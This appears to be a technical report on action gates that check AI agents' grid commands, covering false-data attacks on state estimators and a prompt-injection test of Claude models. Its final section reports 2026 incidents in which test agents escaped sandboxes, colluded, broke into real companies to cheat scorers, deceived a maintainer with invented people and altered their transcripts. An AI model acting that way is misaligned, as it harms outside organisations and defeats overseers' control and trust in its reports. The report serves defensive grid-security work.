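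Shields apply the same principle to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build a shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield either gives the controller a list of safe actions or corrects an unsafe action the controller has chosen. It intervenes only when an action could lead to a violation, even one several steps later. The paper gives the example of a car driving towards a cliff, where the car has to brake long before the edge. A monitor that predicted only the next moment would not detect the danger until the car could no longer stop.

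### Actions in sequence

TwinGridShield checks only one step ahead. Suppose that at two o'clock the plant in the three-bus grid is sending 140 MW to the city, and the agent asks to open the direct line for maintenance. The route through bus 2 would carry 140 MW, below its 150 MW rating, so the gate approves the request. By five o'clock the city needs 170 MW from the plant, and the route is overloaded. The prototype has no command for closing a line, so the agent can only run the expensive generator in the city or cut off customers.

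A shield could block the two o'clock request if its model included the evening peak. But the method from Alshiekh and colleagues requires a simplified model that covers everything the real system might do, and such a model is much harder to build for a grid with thousands of lines than for a car on a road.

Operators already look ahead in a limited way through contingency analysis, which the prototype's safe set omits. If the direct line failed while 285 MW was flowing to the city, all of that power would shift to a route rated at 150 MW. An operator following the usual rules would have limited the transfer to 150 MW from the start, but TwinGridShield accepts 285 MW and even 345 MW. Rafy plans to add contingency analysis.

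Another problem arises when commands that are safe individually arrive close together. At 140 MW, either the direct line or the route through bus 2 could supply the city alone. If one agent requested to open the direct line while another requested to open the route through bus 2, and the gate checked both requests against the same snapshot of the grid, it would approve both and cut the city off from the plant.

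In *Securing Substations through Command Authentication Using On-the-fly Simulation of Power System Dynamics*, Mashima, Chen and colleagues describe an earlier gate for SCADA commands. If a second command arrives before the gate has decided on the first, the gate simulates the second both with and without the first, then uses the result that matches its decision on the first. The number of simulations doubles with every undecided command, so Mashima and colleagues suggest treating an unusually large burst of commands as suspicious in itself.

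### Grids that are already in trouble

A gate that releases only commands with a safe result can prevent an agent from repairing an unsafe grid. Suppose the transfer in the three-bus grid has reached 400 MW, which puts 267 MW on the direct line. The agent can reduce this flow by raising the output of the city's generator, but only in steps of 10 MW. The first step would lower the flow to 260 MW, which is still above the line's 250 MW limit, so the gate blocks the command. Three steps would bring the flow below the limit, but the agent can't take the first, so the line stays overloaded until a person intervenes.

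*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model that had to clear overloads on a small simulated grid, in cases chosen because they needed several actions. The agent recovered in 0 of 21 runs when the gate required a fully safe result, and in all 21 when the gate accepted partial progress.

A gate that adds up all the overloads and accepts any action that reduces the total, or leaves it about the same, can let one line get much worse. If two lines each had an overload of 10, an action that changed them to 19 and 0.1 would reduce the total from 20 to 19.1 while almost doubling the overload on one line. Zhou and colleagues instead require that no new line becomes overloaded and that no existing overload grows by more than about 5%. The best version of the total-based rule led to recovery in 9 of the 21 runs. The gap between the two rules was smaller across their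 full set of 24 cases, where a total-based rule succeeded in 96 of 120 runs and the line-by-line rule in all 120.

The line-by-line rule is also weak over several steps because the increases it permits can compound. If an overload can grow by 5% at each step, it can grow by $1.05^8 - 1 \approx 48\%$ over the eight steps that Zhou and colleagues allowed. Their guarantee, like Rafy's, depends on the simulator matching the real grid.

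Mashima and colleagues use a similar principle. Their gate simulates the grid with and without the command, and blocks the command only if it makes things worse. In one of their simulations, the loss of a generator made the grid break apart after 6 seconds. Operators could respond by disconnecting load at five buses, one after another. The first three cuts only delayed the collapse, to 6.3, 6.8 and then 8.6 seconds, and the fourth prevented it. TwinGridShield's rule would have refused the first three.

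### The seconds after a command

TwinGridShield calculates the flows after the grid has settled, so it can miss a failure in the few seconds before that. Mashima and colleagues simulated the disconnection of one generator on a 37-bus network with a normal frequency of 60 Hz. After the grid settled, every voltage was acceptable and no line carried more than 81% of its limit, so a gate that checks only the settled state would have released the command. Before then, the frequency fell to 58.62 Hz and stayed below 59 Hz for more than seven seconds. The standard they applied allows a dip below 59 Hz to last only a tenth of a second.

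Commands to open lines can have similar effects. In *Impact of Malicious SCADA Commands on Power Grids' Dynamic Responses*, Lin, Kalbarczyk and Iyer found combinations of line openings that caused no overloads in the steady state but made generators swing far enough to trip. No combination they found made the whole system unstable as long as the network stayed connected. But a tripped generator stops supplying power, and the gate would have approved the command without accounting for that loss.

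A gate can simulate these seconds, but the calculation takes longer. Mashima and colleagues needed about one second per command on the 37-bus network, including a margin for communication. They estimated that some emergency commands on that network could wait only 0.9 seconds before the delay caused a violation. On a 2,000-bus network, the simulation alone took around ten seconds.

They suggest letting some commands through without delay, chosen at random or by priority. For an agent, this would break the assumption that every command passes through the gate, and an attacker would try to get a harmful command into the exempt group. A utility can avoid the exemption by giving the agent only work that can wait, such as a planned switching order, which can easily be delayed ten seconds at each step.

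## When the agent and its check rely on the same false data

An action gate like TwinGridShield can protect a grid only if its data is accurate. The gate usually uses the same state estimate and network records as the agent, so one set of false readings can mislead both. *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, a November 2026 preprint by Qianxue Xia of the University of Arkansas, calls this a shared-evidence failure. In Xia's main test, false readings from solar installations led a gate with a network twin to approve 95% of unsafe requests, compared with about 3% for a gate that also used independent meters.

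The test involves a local distribution grid with many distributed energy resources (DERs), which are small generators, batteries and controllable loads. Solar panels raise the voltage around them when they export power, so the utility sometimes caps their output. The American standard that Xia uses sets the upper limit at 1.05 times the rated voltage.

Suppose an agent asks to lift the cap on a group of solar installations, which would raise the voltage at the end of a street by 0.010. The true voltage there is 1.044, but an attacker has falsified the installations' readings, lowering the state estimate to 1.038. A household smart meter, which reports through a separate system, shows 1.043.

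| Source of the starting voltage | Before the action | After a rise of 0.010 | Within the 1.05 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True voltage | 1.044 | 1.054 | No |
| Falsified state estimate | 1.038 | 1.048 | Yes |
| Independent smart meter | 1.043 | 1.053 | No |

The agent and the gate both calculate 1.048, so the gate appears to confirm the agent's result. The smart meter shows the breach even though it reads slightly low.

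### How a state estimator tests its readings

In a simplified linear form, with a matrix $H$ that describes how each reading depends on the state $x$, the estimator fits the measurements $z_i$ by calculating

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \sum_i \frac{\big(z_i - (Hx)_i\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of meter $i$. Accurate meters therefore count for more. The gaps that remain between the readings and the fitted values are called residuals.

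*Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the usual tests for bad data. The chi-square test adds up the squared residuals, scaled by each meter's expected error, and raises an alarm if the total is larger than ordinary errors would plausibly produce. Another test checks for a single reading with an unusually large residual.

Both tests depend on readings that contradict each other. If 100 kW flows into a junction and two lines carry away 60 and 40 kW, a meter that reports 90 kW instead of 60 will stand out. But if someone also changes the incoming reading to 130 kW, the figures add up again. In general, an attacker can choose a false state $\hat{x} + c$ and add $Hc$ to the readings. The estimate then moves by $c$, but the residuals don't change:

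$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

Liu, Ning and Reiter described such an attack in 2009. They used a simplified linear model of the grid and assumed that the attacker knew the network's layout and electrical properties. Real grids follow the full AC equations, so an attacker who relies on the simplified model is more likely to set off an alarm, according to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026). An attacker who knows the utility's current state estimate can avoid this problem.

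Keeping the network model secret may not be enough protection either. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, argue that residual tests can miss any false readings that a real grid could have produced, even if the attacker lacks detailed knowledge of the network. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* adds a check based on the closed loops in a transmission network. This check detected data-driven attacks in simulations of up to 118 buses. It would probably help less on distribution grids, because most of them branch like trees and have few loops.

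### Why solar readings can move the estimate

Distribution grids have few meters that report continuously, so utilities fill the gaps with load forecasts. In Xia's test, the forecasts had a typical error of 30%. The estimator gives the forecasts little weight, so it has few reliable readings to check a false reading from a solar installation against.

Xia calculated how much of a change in each reading would show up in its own residual. For a solar installation's reported output, the median was 1%. If an attacker made such a reading 100 kW too low, the estimate would fall by about 99 kW, leaving a residual of about 1 kW. An attacker can also lower the installation's reported voltage to match the false output, because both readings pass through the same cloud service.

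In the main attack, the largest change to any reported solar voltage was typically about half a percent. The chi-square total rose by a median of 0.9, but a rise of about 30 was needed to set off the alarm.

These results assume a strong attacker who controls every solar reading on the feeder (a local distribution line and its branches) and knows the utility's network model and other measurements. When Xia limited the attacker to readings from the installations whose cap the agent's request would lift, the gate with bad-data tests approved 39% of unsafe requests instead of 95%.

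Even after detecting the attack, the utility may be unable to estimate the voltage in that part of the grid, because discarding the suspect readings can leave it with too little data.

### Access to solar readings

Most of these readings come from inverters, the devices that convert the panels' direct current to alternating current. Many inverters report to their manufacturer's cloud service, so a single break-in could expose thousands of sites. The security company Forescout (2025) found 46 vulnerabilities in products from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA, three of the world's ten leading inverter vendors. Some of these vulnerabilities would have let an attacker take over Growatt inverters through the cloud. All three vendors have since fixed the problems.

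Another flaw exposed the live data of other Sungrow owners. In *Sungrow web portal full disclosure*, Pasman (2026) reports that the messages from a 20-second period came from inverters producing more than 400 MW in total. The researchers suspected that the same access would let them change settings, but didn't try because they feared causing damage. Sungrow fixed this flaw on 6 June 2025, according to DIVD's *Sungrow's iSolarCloud MQTT lacking permissions* (2025).

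In August 2026, researchers found that they could enter accounts on the same Sungrow platform without the required authentication. Sungrow patched the flaw three days after receiving the report, according to pv magazine's *Sungrow patches iSolarCloud vulnerability after security researchers gain access* (2026). In *Sans mot de passe ni alerte*, Guyot (2026) puts the number of exposed installations in Europe at about 470,000. Sungrow disputes the scope and reports no sign that anyone exploited the flaw.

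Attackers may be able to reach solar and wind systems directly, without going through a vendor's cloud. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the company Modat found 7,942 such systems in Europe with interfaces open to the internet (PV Tech, *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks*). Some of these interfaces let visitors control an entire solar park.

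Real attacks have so far done less damage than these flaws would allow. In December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms. CERT Polska judges in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that their aim was purely destructive. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they disrupted communications but didn't interrupt generation. The German broadcaster DW knows of no case in which someone used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

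European experts worry most about an attacker who switches off many inverters at once. A group advising the European Commission ranks manufacturers' cloud platforms among three high-risk routes for such an attack. Clubic's *Des pirates pourraient éteindre des milliers de panneaux solaires à distance* reports that the group measured the danger against the 3,000 MW that the continental grid keeps in reserve. An attacker can mislead a gate on a much smaller scale, by falsifying the readings from one feeder. Xia's test feeder had 8.13 MW of solar capacity. But the false readings must be consistent with one another, which makes this attack harder than cutting a communication link or viewing someone else's data.

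### Rechecking the limit with independent meters

Xia's proposed gate first runs the usual checks with the network twin and the bad-data tests. If the request passes, the gate reads four smart meters and calculates the final voltage again from each reading:

$$y_j + \Delta\hat{v}_j \le V_{\max} + \tau.$$

Here $y_j$ is the reading at meter $j$, $\Delta\hat{v}_j$ is the voltage rise the twin predicts there, $V_{\max}$ is 1.05, and $\tau$ is a tolerance, which Xia set to zero in the main test. The rule must hold at all four meters.

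A simpler check would compare the meter with the state estimate and raise an alarm if they differ. In the example, the meter reads 1.043 and the estimate is 1.038. Xia gives the meters a typical error of about 0.003, so a gap of 0.005 could easily be chance. Adding the predicted rise to the meter reading, however, gives 1.053, which is over the limit regardless of the estimate. In the test, the simple comparison still approved 58% of unsafe requests under attack.

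Meter errors also make the new rule less reliable. In the example, a single meter would read 1.040 or less about one time in ten, and the gate would then miss the breach. If the true voltage were 1.038, the request would be safe, but the same meter would read above 1.040 about a quarter of the time, and the gate would refuse the request.

The gate reads the meters where the action would raise the voltage most, which Xia calls the action's footprint. If it instead read the meters where the estimated voltage was highest, an attacker could lower the estimate at the most dangerous point and keep the gate from reading the meter there. When Xia chose meters by estimated voltage, unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%.

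Finally, the gate applies part of the request as a trial step and compares the measured change in voltage with the predicted one. The trial step is half of the request if the voltage would stay within the limit even with a response 1.5 times as large as predicted, and a quarter otherwise. If the twin predicts a rise of 0.005 and the meters show 0.010, the twin probably has the wrong model of the feeder. A meter that always reads slightly low doesn't affect this comparison, because the error is the same before and after the step. If any check fails, the gate refuses the request and refers it to an operator.

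### The 123-bus test

Xia tested the gates on a simulated 123-bus feeder with 26 solar installations. One computer model represented the real grid, and the gates used a separate model with its own measurements and records. The gates' information about the grid could therefore be wrong, unlike in TwinGridShield's main experiment.

The test covered 1,654 requests to lift caps on solar output, some with false readings, some with wrong records and some with accurate data. Xia set them near the voltage limit. Safe requests would bring the highest voltage on the feeder to between 1.04 and 1.0495, and unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065. Approving an unsafe request would therefore break the voltage standard, but the voltage would stay well below the level that quickly damages equipment.

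| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false solar readings | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase records | Safe requests refused, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network twin with bad-data tests | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| The same with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Second reading through the solar cloud | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Four smart meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
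| Limit rechecked with four smart meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Limit rechecked, then a trial step | 3% | 12% | 22% |

Without the attack's false readings, the gate with bad-data tests would have refused 99% of the unsafe requests in the test. Asking the solar installations for a second reading hardly helped, because the attacker could send the same false values again. Safety margins helped only if they also blocked many safe requests, because an attacker who knows the margin can lower the estimate a little further.

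The 95% and 3% figures come from 147 unsafe requests, so the true rate for the full new gate could plausibly be between 1.3% and 7.3%. The 3% figure doesn't hold against an attacker who studies the gate. Tailored attacks got 87% of unsafe requests through an early version and 20% through a corrected one.

The new gate also refused 22% of safe requests, all of which lay within 1% of the limit. Most of the refused requests were very close to it. The recheck without the trial step refused 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. A utility would therefore see fewer refusals if most of its requests were further from the limit. When a safe request was refused, solar owners would still lose some output, or operators some time.

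When the gate reads more meters, it approves fewer unsafe requests but refuses more safe ones. With one meter, it approved 19% of unsafe requests and refused 11% of safe ones. With sixteen, it approved 0.2% of unsafe requests and refused 37% of safe ones. Refusals rise because each extra meter adds another chance that an error will push a safe request over the limit.

A utility might prefer to add the smart-meter readings to its state estimator, which already combines different sources. Xia compared this approach with the direct recheck, setting both to refuse about the same share of safe requests. The estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests, and the direct recheck approved 8%. Because the estimator combined the meter readings with the false solar readings, adding the meters typically removed only 16% of the error. In the street example, this would raise the estimate from 1.038 to about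 1.039, and the request would still look safe at 1.049.

Xia closed most of the gap by setting the estimator to give all solar readings much less weight. This requires the utility to know in advance which data to distrust. When the attacker controlled only the installations in the request, the adjusted estimator approved 8.1 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the recheck did.

Results from one feeder can't show how often these methods would succeed elsewhere. The simulation also used snapshots of a grid that had already settled, and assumed that smart meters return readings instantly. In practice, on-demand readings take minutes, and clouds could change the solar output in that time.

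### When the records are wrong

Most distribution grids carry power on three conductors, called phases, and many homes connect to only one of them. Utilities don't always know which one. If the records list a solar installation on phase A when it is on phase B, the network twin predicts a voltage rise on the wrong phase.

Smart meters help less with this error because the utility uses the same records to decide which phase each meter is on. The gate may read a meter on phase A correctly and still miss the overvoltage on phase B. Rechecking the limit therefore reduced unsafe approvals only from 42% to 28%. The trial step cut them to 12% because it measures how the real feeder responds. The full gate also refused 30% of the safe requests in these cases, although Xia counts those refusals as correct warnings about a bad model.

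Other errors were easier to detect. When the records wrongly showed that an inverter was helping control voltage, unsafe approvals fell from 12% to 3%. Bad-data tests alone caught a switch recorded in the wrong position, but then the gate refused every safe request as well. Operators would have to correct the record before the gate became useful again.

### Three Claude models with access to independent meters

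The figures so far don't depend on who proposes an action. Xia then gave the task to three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The agents could run the state estimator and the network twin, read up to 12 smart meters and apply one trial step. They could then approve, reduce, reject or escalate each request. Every result included a label naming its source.

Xia expected the agents to fail like the ordinary gate because both received the same false estimate. Instead, the agents read smart meters without being told to in 89% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model. When the readings were higher than the estimate, they reduced, rejected or escalated the request. Under two versions of the false-data attack, none of their 174 decisions on unsafe requests led to a violation. A simple script, which relied on the estimate and the twin, approved all of those requests.

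The 174 decisions cover only 29 different requests, each tested with three models and two attacks, so they are weaker evidence than 174 separate cases. Xia also designed the tools, and a utility's agent couldn't have made the same check without a connection to smart meters.

An attacker could persuade the agents not to check properly. Xia added a note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar installations, saying that verification wasn't required. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the installations and none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. Three unsafe approvals in 87 decisions is a low rate, but Xia used a single fixed message, and a live attacker could adapt.

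Adding verification rules to the prompt didn't reliably help when phase records were wrong. The three models caused 5 violations in 69 decisions on unsafe requests without the rules and 7 with them. The difference could be chance, but the rules themselves had a weakness, because a script that followed them exactly still caused 6 violations in 23 requests. Rules simple enough to put in a prompt were less precise than the statistical tests in the gate.

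Xia then applied the new gate to the decisions the agents had made without one. The gate removed seven of their eight violations and added none. The remaining violation was a partial approval made when the phase records were wrong, which took the voltage to 1.0524. A result this one-sided is unlikely to be chance across the three models together, but there were too few violations to show a benefit for any single model.

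The agents were also more cautious than necessary. On safe requests with accurate data, they released 68% to 76% of the requested solar output, mainly because they approved requests only in part. The script that trusted the estimate, combined with the new gate, released 96%. Adding the gate after the agents reduced their figure by at most 4 percentage points, so the agents caused most of the lost output.

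### Making the checker mandatory

In a later test, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the new gate as a tool they could call before submitting an action. In one version, using it was optional. In the other, an action went ahead only if the checker had approved exactly that change. The table shows how many of 164 unsafe requests ended in a violation, including any caused by a trial step.

| Who submitted the action | Checker optional | Checker mandatory |
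|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 14 |
| Script that submits only actions the checker has approved | 11 | 11 |
| Script that never calls the checker | 72 | 0 |

Making the checker mandatory didn't reduce the agents' violations, and the small increases could be chance. This is compatible with the earlier trial, which added the checker to decisions that agents had made without it, so it could correct checks they had skipped or done badly. In the second trial, Haiku already used the checker in 93% of episodes when it was optional, and Sonnet used it in all of them, so requiring it added few checks.

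If an agent skips the checker on a share $s$ of unsafe requests, its violation rate is roughly

$$s\,q_{\text{unchecked}} + (1-s)\,q_{\text{checked}}.$$

The two scripts give estimates of these rates. The script that never called the checker had violations in 72 of 164 cases (44%), and the one that always relied on it had violations in 11 (6.7%). Both agents' violation rates were already close to 6.7% when the checker was optional. An agent that skipped the checker on a fifth of unsafe requests would have a rate of about 14%, and a mandatory check would cut that by about half.

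A utility still has reason to make the check mandatory, because it can't be sure that every model will use the tool, or keep using it after an update or under a more persuasive attack. In the trial, the requirement reduced the solar output released on safe requests by 5 points for Haiku and 2 points for Sonnet, and neither difference was statistically significant. The requirement prevented every violation by the script that never called the checker, but only because it blocked all of the script's actions, including the safe ones.

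Preventing the remaining violations requires a better checker. Nearly all came from wrong phase records, mostly after the smaller trial step. When the checker tried a quarter of the requested change, 44 of the 135 agent actions it approved were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 when it tried half. A larger trial makes a modelling error easier to measure, but it is also more likely to push the real voltage over the limit. Xia suggests a second meter reading as another way to reduce the noise, which would take more time but wouldn't require a larger change to the grid.

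## AI agents that exceeded their permitted scope in 2026

An action gate can protect a grid only if the agent has no other route to the equipment. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment through a route OpenAI hadn't known about, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. No attacker directed them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported related incidents soon afterwards. All of these agents were being tested on their hacking ability, so the incidents are an imperfect guide to how an agent would behave at a utility.

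### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from the target program. The instructions allowed the agent to use only the flaw named in the task.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal repository. They left each other messages in the repository, exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems using credentials they found exposed online.

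*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in five days. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't plan to release. The others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

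According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. The first explanation had been that the agents wanted the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test, and OpenAI's report also describes the behaviour as cheating by finding solutions online.

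OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated, so the attack did not help them reach their goal.

### Impossible tasks and missed warnings

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

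The unsolvable tasks and the shared repository were the operator's mistakes, but they don't fully explain what the agents did. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment. They joined because they expected the results to help them cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, though they aren't a typical sample because most had reached the board while looking for a way to cheat.

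OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages in the repository. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the repository as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the repository, and investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the flaw, switched to a fresh copy of the repository and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents had a new message board by the next day.

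OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses for customers. These include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an "auto-review" in which a second model checks risky tool calls. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal product software and instructions could cut the rate at which agents attacked infrastructure by more than 99%. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI ran these tests on its own products, and the METR investigation didn't assess the safeguards.

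Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though they write that the company removed nothing important without saying so. The number of agents involved is fairly well established, but their motive is inferred from what the agents wrote.

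### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that in six of those runs, its models had broken into three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had to find a flag on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connected, so they didn't have to break out of the test environment. The models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring.

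In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It later withdrew that explanation. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task. It also found that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

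To test this, Anthropic restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model carried on in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

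The configuration error let the models reach real companies, but these experiments suggest that correcting a model's mistaken beliefs about its environment wouldn't always have stopped it. Anthropic also found that the classifiers it uses with a later model would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation.

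### AISI's 122 test runs

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

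AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had assumed the models' training made this unnecessary. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But agents also exceeded their scope in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't be the only cause. AISI doesn't yet know when the agents recognised they were affecting the real world.

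Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions and nine of the 10 runs in which they occurred. It took part in 43 runs, so it exceeded its scope in about a fifth of them, compared with one run in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't reliable failure rates, because most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

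The other incidents do not provide a rate that a utility could use either. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that figure would be meaningful only if Anthropic knew how many of those runs had given the model a comparable opportunity.

### How the operators found out

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the operator recognised it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | An alert about later activity on OpenAI's own systems |
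| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | A search of old transcripts |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | Preparing transcripts for METR |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual outgoing data |

AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert, although its monitoring wasn't designed to watch the agents in real time. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Anthropic began trying to notify the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed anything. A utility in their position would have needed its own monitoring to learn of the intrusion sooner.

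### Near misses for infrastructure

Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should treat these incidents as near misses. He writes that AI can find and exploit a vulnerability within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. He wants them to install security updates faster, divide their networks into separate zones, limit each account's permissions, and keep backups of known safe settings. One of the METR investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face case "a major warning shot".

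Simonovich doesn't give a source for the 15 minutes, but the Hugging Face attack was fast. The agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Anthropic's models succeeded with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the research model scanned about 9,000 targets before finding one it could enter. An agent could attack a utility with a poorly protected website in the same way, without anyone having chosen the utility as a target. Simonovich's recommendations would help equally against such an agent and a human attacker.

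The comparison is weaker for the equipment that runs a grid, because the affected systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI describe are cloud servers, databases, code repositories and other ordinary IT. None of the three describes an agent operating physical equipment. Anthropic hasn't named the organisations its models entered, so outsiders can't check whether any of them runs infrastructure. An agent that broke into a utility's office network would still have to get into the operational technology network and then issue commands that caused physical damage. The 2026 incidents don't show whether current agents could do that.

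An agent that writes switching orders has not been told to hack, and Anthropic considers its models' behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. That is plausible, but OpenAI's training records contain exceptions. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break into the software repository to get them. Another had to publish a social media post with a particular time stamp. The website offered no way to set this, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time.

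These were ordinary office tasks, although the models were still in training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for such workarounds, and that the behaviour became more common during one of the research model's training runs. A utility that buys an agent can't easily find out whether its supplier's training had the same effect.

The missing safeguards are another reason for caution, since a supplier would normally leave them on for a customer. But some of them would help less on a grid. A classifier that looks for hacking is unlikely to block an agent that uses a valid account to open the wrong breaker. An action gate is meant to catch that kind of error.

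A utility also would not run thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did. This makes a large coordinated attack less likely, but the model worked alone in each of Anthropic's seven runs.

### What a utility can apply to its own agent

A grid agent will often have tasks it can't complete. The optimiser may find no schedule within the limits, the data archive may be down, or the action gate may reject every plan. At OpenAI, agents began looking for forbidden workarounds when they hit obstacles like these. An agent that can't relieve the overload between Seattle and Renton might find an engineer's password in an old maintenance document and use it to send the command directly, bypassing a gate like TwinGridShield.

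The utility could reduce the pressure by counting "no safe plan found, passed to the operator" as a completed task and making sure that the agent can always end its work this way. It could also write down which systems the agent may use. Clear limits would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but OpenAI's agents had explicit rules and spent days looking for ways around them, so passwords and network barriers have to enforce the same limits.

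Those barriers should cover shared services as well as direct connections. OpenAI had blocked its agents from the internet but not from a repository that could reach the internet. On a grid, the equivalent might be a data archive that both the office network and OT can use. An agent permitted only to read the archive's reports could still have a path into OT if the archive's software had a flaw.

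A configuration error like Anthropic's could also happen in grid work. Engineers would normally test a switching agent on a digital twin of the network and tell it that the grid is simulated. If a wrong setting connected the agent to the live SCADA system, it could open real breakers while following its instructions exactly. The engineers shouldn't rely on the agent to notice, since Mythos 5 dismissed the evidence. They can give the test system credentials that don't work on the live grid, and confirm before each test that the two aren't connected.

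An agent's record may not be enough to reconstruct what happened. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents they studied had altered parts of their transcripts to make it look as if they had run a different command. All the cases they found were small trials, and the setup for the alterations was visible in the transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the two reports refer to different records. A utility can avoid this uncertainty by comparing the agent's log with the commands that SCADA received.

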